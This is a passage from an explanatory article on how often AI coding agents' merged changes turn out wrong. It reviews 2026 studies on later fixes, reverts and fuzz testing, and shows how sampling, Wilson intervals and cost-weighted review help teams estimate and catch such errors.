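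Asking agents to look harder had mixed results. The paper's introduction reports that popular code-review skills, which are packaged instructions for an agent, did not help. Its detailed results are more favourable for the review commands built into Claude Code and Codex. The table converts the published rates into counts out of 212 tasks. Each cell shows how many patches avoided the later defect, out of those that passed the original tests:

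| Model | No extra instruction | Told to consider edge cases | Told to review its finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 of 165 | 69 of 160 | 76 of 145 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 of 179 | 67 of 175 | 51 of 148 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 of 127 | 29 of 95 | 39 of 121 |

Reviewing its own work made Opus fail 20 more of the original tasks, but cut the number of passing patches with the later defect from 113 to 69. A developer might well accept this tradeoff, because the original tests catch the extra failures but not the hidden defects. The extra failures came at least partly from agents changing too much. In a task from the web library aiohttp, Opus foresaw the later defect when given the edge-case instruction, but also made unnecessary changes that broke the original task. Even with the review command, nearly half of Opus's passing patches still had the defect.

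### What happens after a merge

Researchers who study merged code can't count errors that nobody has found, so they look for traces such as warnings, later repairs and reverts. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written for Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, on each project before and after the fix. By their count, 190 of the fixes, or 16%, introduced at least one new issue.

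Of the 1,190 issues SonarQube reported, 1,059 were "code smells", such as repeated text or overly complicated functions, and only 48 were probable bugs. Nearly half of the probable bugs were calls that gave a function the wrong number of inputs, which can crash a program. The study did not compare these results with human fixes. SonarQube also can't detect whether a fix does what the requester needs, so the share of wrong fixes could be higher or lower than 16%.

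Later repairs are closer to what a developer wants to know. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for fixes that projects merged within 30 days of an earlier pull request. For 22.9% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, a later fix changed at least one of the same files, but many of those fixes were unrelated to the earlier change. People and an AI model compared the fixes with the earlier pull requests and found that 4.5% of the agents' pull requests had a fix that directly corrected them.

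Over a shared period, the rate was 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a direct fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The true rates are probably higher for both groups, because the method missed repairs that were in other files or took longer than 30 days. More than half of the defects in Foresight-SWE would have fallen outside that window.

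The researchers also looked for signs, visible at the time of the merge, that a pull request would later need a fix. Pull requests that needed a fix and those that didn't were nearly identical in their number of commits and in how much the code had changed since the agent first submitted it. Those that needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within a single project, however, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a direct fix. The number of commits it took to finish a change may therefore be a better warning than anything in the finished code.

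The evidence from reverts is less consistent. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, estimated that projects reverted 11.5% of people's merged pull requests within 90 days, compared with 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were not clearly different from the human rate. Kraishan looked for revert messages among later commits to each pull request's most-changed file. This method misses code that someone rewrote without a revert message, and may count reverts of other changes to the same file. Users also choose which agent gets which task, so Codex may have had easier work.

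*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for about a year. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines about as often as people's, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for agents' lines. The maintenance burden of agents' code was about 6% greater for every additional ten percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. Projects that merged more changes without review may have had other weaknesses too, so the lack of review may not explain the whole difference.

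By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) did not find a higher risk of bugs in agents' contributions when it traced bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. It identified the fixes crudely, by words such as "fix" and "crash" in commit messages.

Differences in method explain at least some of this disagreement. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 versions of one analysis on the same 854,139 lines. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across projects showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human-written code. Only three did once the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. They also applied the designs of five published studies to their own data and found that a single choice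 of method could change each result. Xia and Miller's finding about corrective changes depended on how the researchers classified the purpose of later commits.

The evidence for extra repairs is therefore reasonable but not strong, and the excess looks modest. None of these figures measure how much harm an error did before someone fixed it.

### Programs that failed less often than the originals

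Agents can also write more reliable code than people have. Shafique and colleagues used fuzz testing to compare their ten finished Linux programs with the latest standard versions. Fuzz testing feeds a program large amounts of random or deliberately varied input and records whether it crashes or hangs. They used 4,280 random inputs and AFL++, a tool that keeps altering the inputs that reach new parts of the code.

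The researchers traced each failure to its cause, so that many inputs with the same effect counted once. They found 19 distinct failures in the standard programs and five in the agents' versions:

| Version | Crashes | Hangs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard programs | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Agents' programs | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Both crashes in the agents' programs came from existing libraries that the standard versions also used. The agents avoided several old kinds of mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list in memory, but their code was inefficient. On one 100 MB file, their version of the indexing program `ptx` took about ten minutes, while the standard version took 15 seconds.

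This is good evidence that agents can write robust code, especially since people have used and corrected the standard programs for decades. The larger programs were similar in length to the originals, so the agents didn't succeed merely by writing less. But the workflow was far more thorough than a developer's glance at a plan and a test result. Separate agents repeatedly searched for security flaws with specialised tools, though the researchers did not let them use fuzz testing. An experienced person directed the process and had already found the missing features in `make` by building real software.

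Fuzz testing also measures only one part of correctness. A crash is wrong under almost any requirements, so developers can fuzz a program without specifying what it should do. An agent's misunderstanding of the requirements therefore doesn't affect the test, but the test can't reveal it either. A program that quickly returns a wrong answer without crashing will pass. The agents' file-transfer program avoided one crash because it never set up support for international characters, and it silently discarded such characters when a user typed them. The shop's delivery rule would also pass a fuzz test, however many customers received free delivery by mistake.

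### Reading a random sample

A team can estimate how many errors its signals miss by reading some accepted changes in full. Suppose the shop's developers list all 806 changes they accepted over the past few months, choose 50 at random, and find that seven are wrong. They would estimate that 14% of the accepted changes, or about 113, are wrong.

A different 50 changes would probably have given a somewhat different answer. A Wilson interval, which *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* recommends over the simpler textbook method because it is more reliable for proportions near 0 or 1, shows the likely range. For an observed share p in a sample of n changes, the 95% interval is

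[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.14 and n = 50, this gives roughly 7% to 26%, or between 56 and 211 wrong changes. That range is wide, but a team that had assumed an error rate of 1% would still know that it was badly mistaken. If the developers read 200 changes and found 28 wrong, the estimate would still be 14%, but the range would narrow to about 10% to 19%. If they read 50 and found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

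Reading a sample of 50 changes takes about 25 hours, or two hours a week for three months, if the changes average 150 lines and a developer reads 300 lines an hour. The developer should start from the original request and ask the requester what was needed before looking at the agent's summary. Running the program and looking at other code that depends on the change also helps.

Even a careful reader misses errors. If a reader catches 70% of them, finding seven wrong changes suggests that there are about ten, or 20% of the sample. Two people can estimate the share a reader catches by reading the same sample separately. If the first finds six wrong changes and the second finds five, with four in common, the second has caught two-thirds of the first reader's finds. If the second reader catches two-thirds of all the wrong changes, the total is about 7.5. Together the two readers found seven,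 so they seem to have missed few. This estimate assumes that the readers err independently, and it will be too low if some errors are hard for both to see.

The readers may also disagree about what counts as wrong, as reviewers did in METR's study, so the team should separate faults from matters of taste. It can check the same 50 changes again after three months to see whether any have needed repairs, since some defects will appear only then.

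### Why suspicious changes give the wrong answer

Developers with little time may prefer to audit only the changes that look suspicious, such as those with long diffs or vague summaries. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how many there are.

Suppose 100 of the shop's 806 accepted changes look suspicious. Forty of those are wrong, as are 80 of the 706 that look fine, so 120 changes are wrong in total, or about 15%. A developer who reads 50 of the suspicious changes will find about 20 wrong ones. If the developer applies that 40% rate to all 806 changes, the estimate will be 322 wrong changes. If the developer applies it only to the suspicious changes and assumes the rest are fine, the estimate will be 40. The second mistake is more dangerous because it leaves out the 80 wrong changes that passed every check.

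A team can study both groups if it keeps them separate. Suppose the developers read 25 random changes from each group and find errors in ten of the suspicious changes and three of the others, or 40% and 12%. Weighting these rates by group size gives (0.40 × 100 + 0.12 × 706) ÷ 806, or about 15%, which is close to the true rate. Dividing the 13 errors by the 50 changes read would have given 26%.

Customer complaints are biased in a similar way. People who receive too small a refund usually complain, but people who receive free delivery by mistake rarely do.

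### Choosing what to read by the cost of an error

The share of wrong changes doesn't tell a developer which ones to read, because a small chance of an expensive error can matter more than a large chance of a cheap one. Reading a change is worthwhile on average if

P(change is wrong) × P(reader catches the error) × cost of the error > cost of reading

Suppose it costs the shop €40 in a developer's time to read a change, and the developer catches 70% of errors. The other figures are also invented, except that the delivery error costs €10 a day for 88 days, the median time before a repair in Foresight-SWE:

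| Change | Chance that it is wrong | Cost of an error | Average saving from reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a button | 14% | €20 | €2 |
| Free-delivery rule | 14% | €880 | €86 |
| Refund calculation | 2% | €10,000 | €140 |

The refund change is the least likely to be wrong but the most worth reading. The delivery rule is worth reading mainly because nobody would notice an error in it for weeks. If a monitor could catch it within two days, the error would cost €20, and the developer could reasonably leave the code unread. Feature flags, backups and quick reverts also limit the damage from some errors, but they can't make customers' addresses private again once strangers have copied them.

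Random samples also often miss rare, severe errors. If one accepted change in 200 contains a severe error, a sample of 50 has about a 78% chance of including none (0.995⁵⁰). The shop should therefore read every change that can pay out money, delete records or expose customers' data, and use random samples to monitor the rest.
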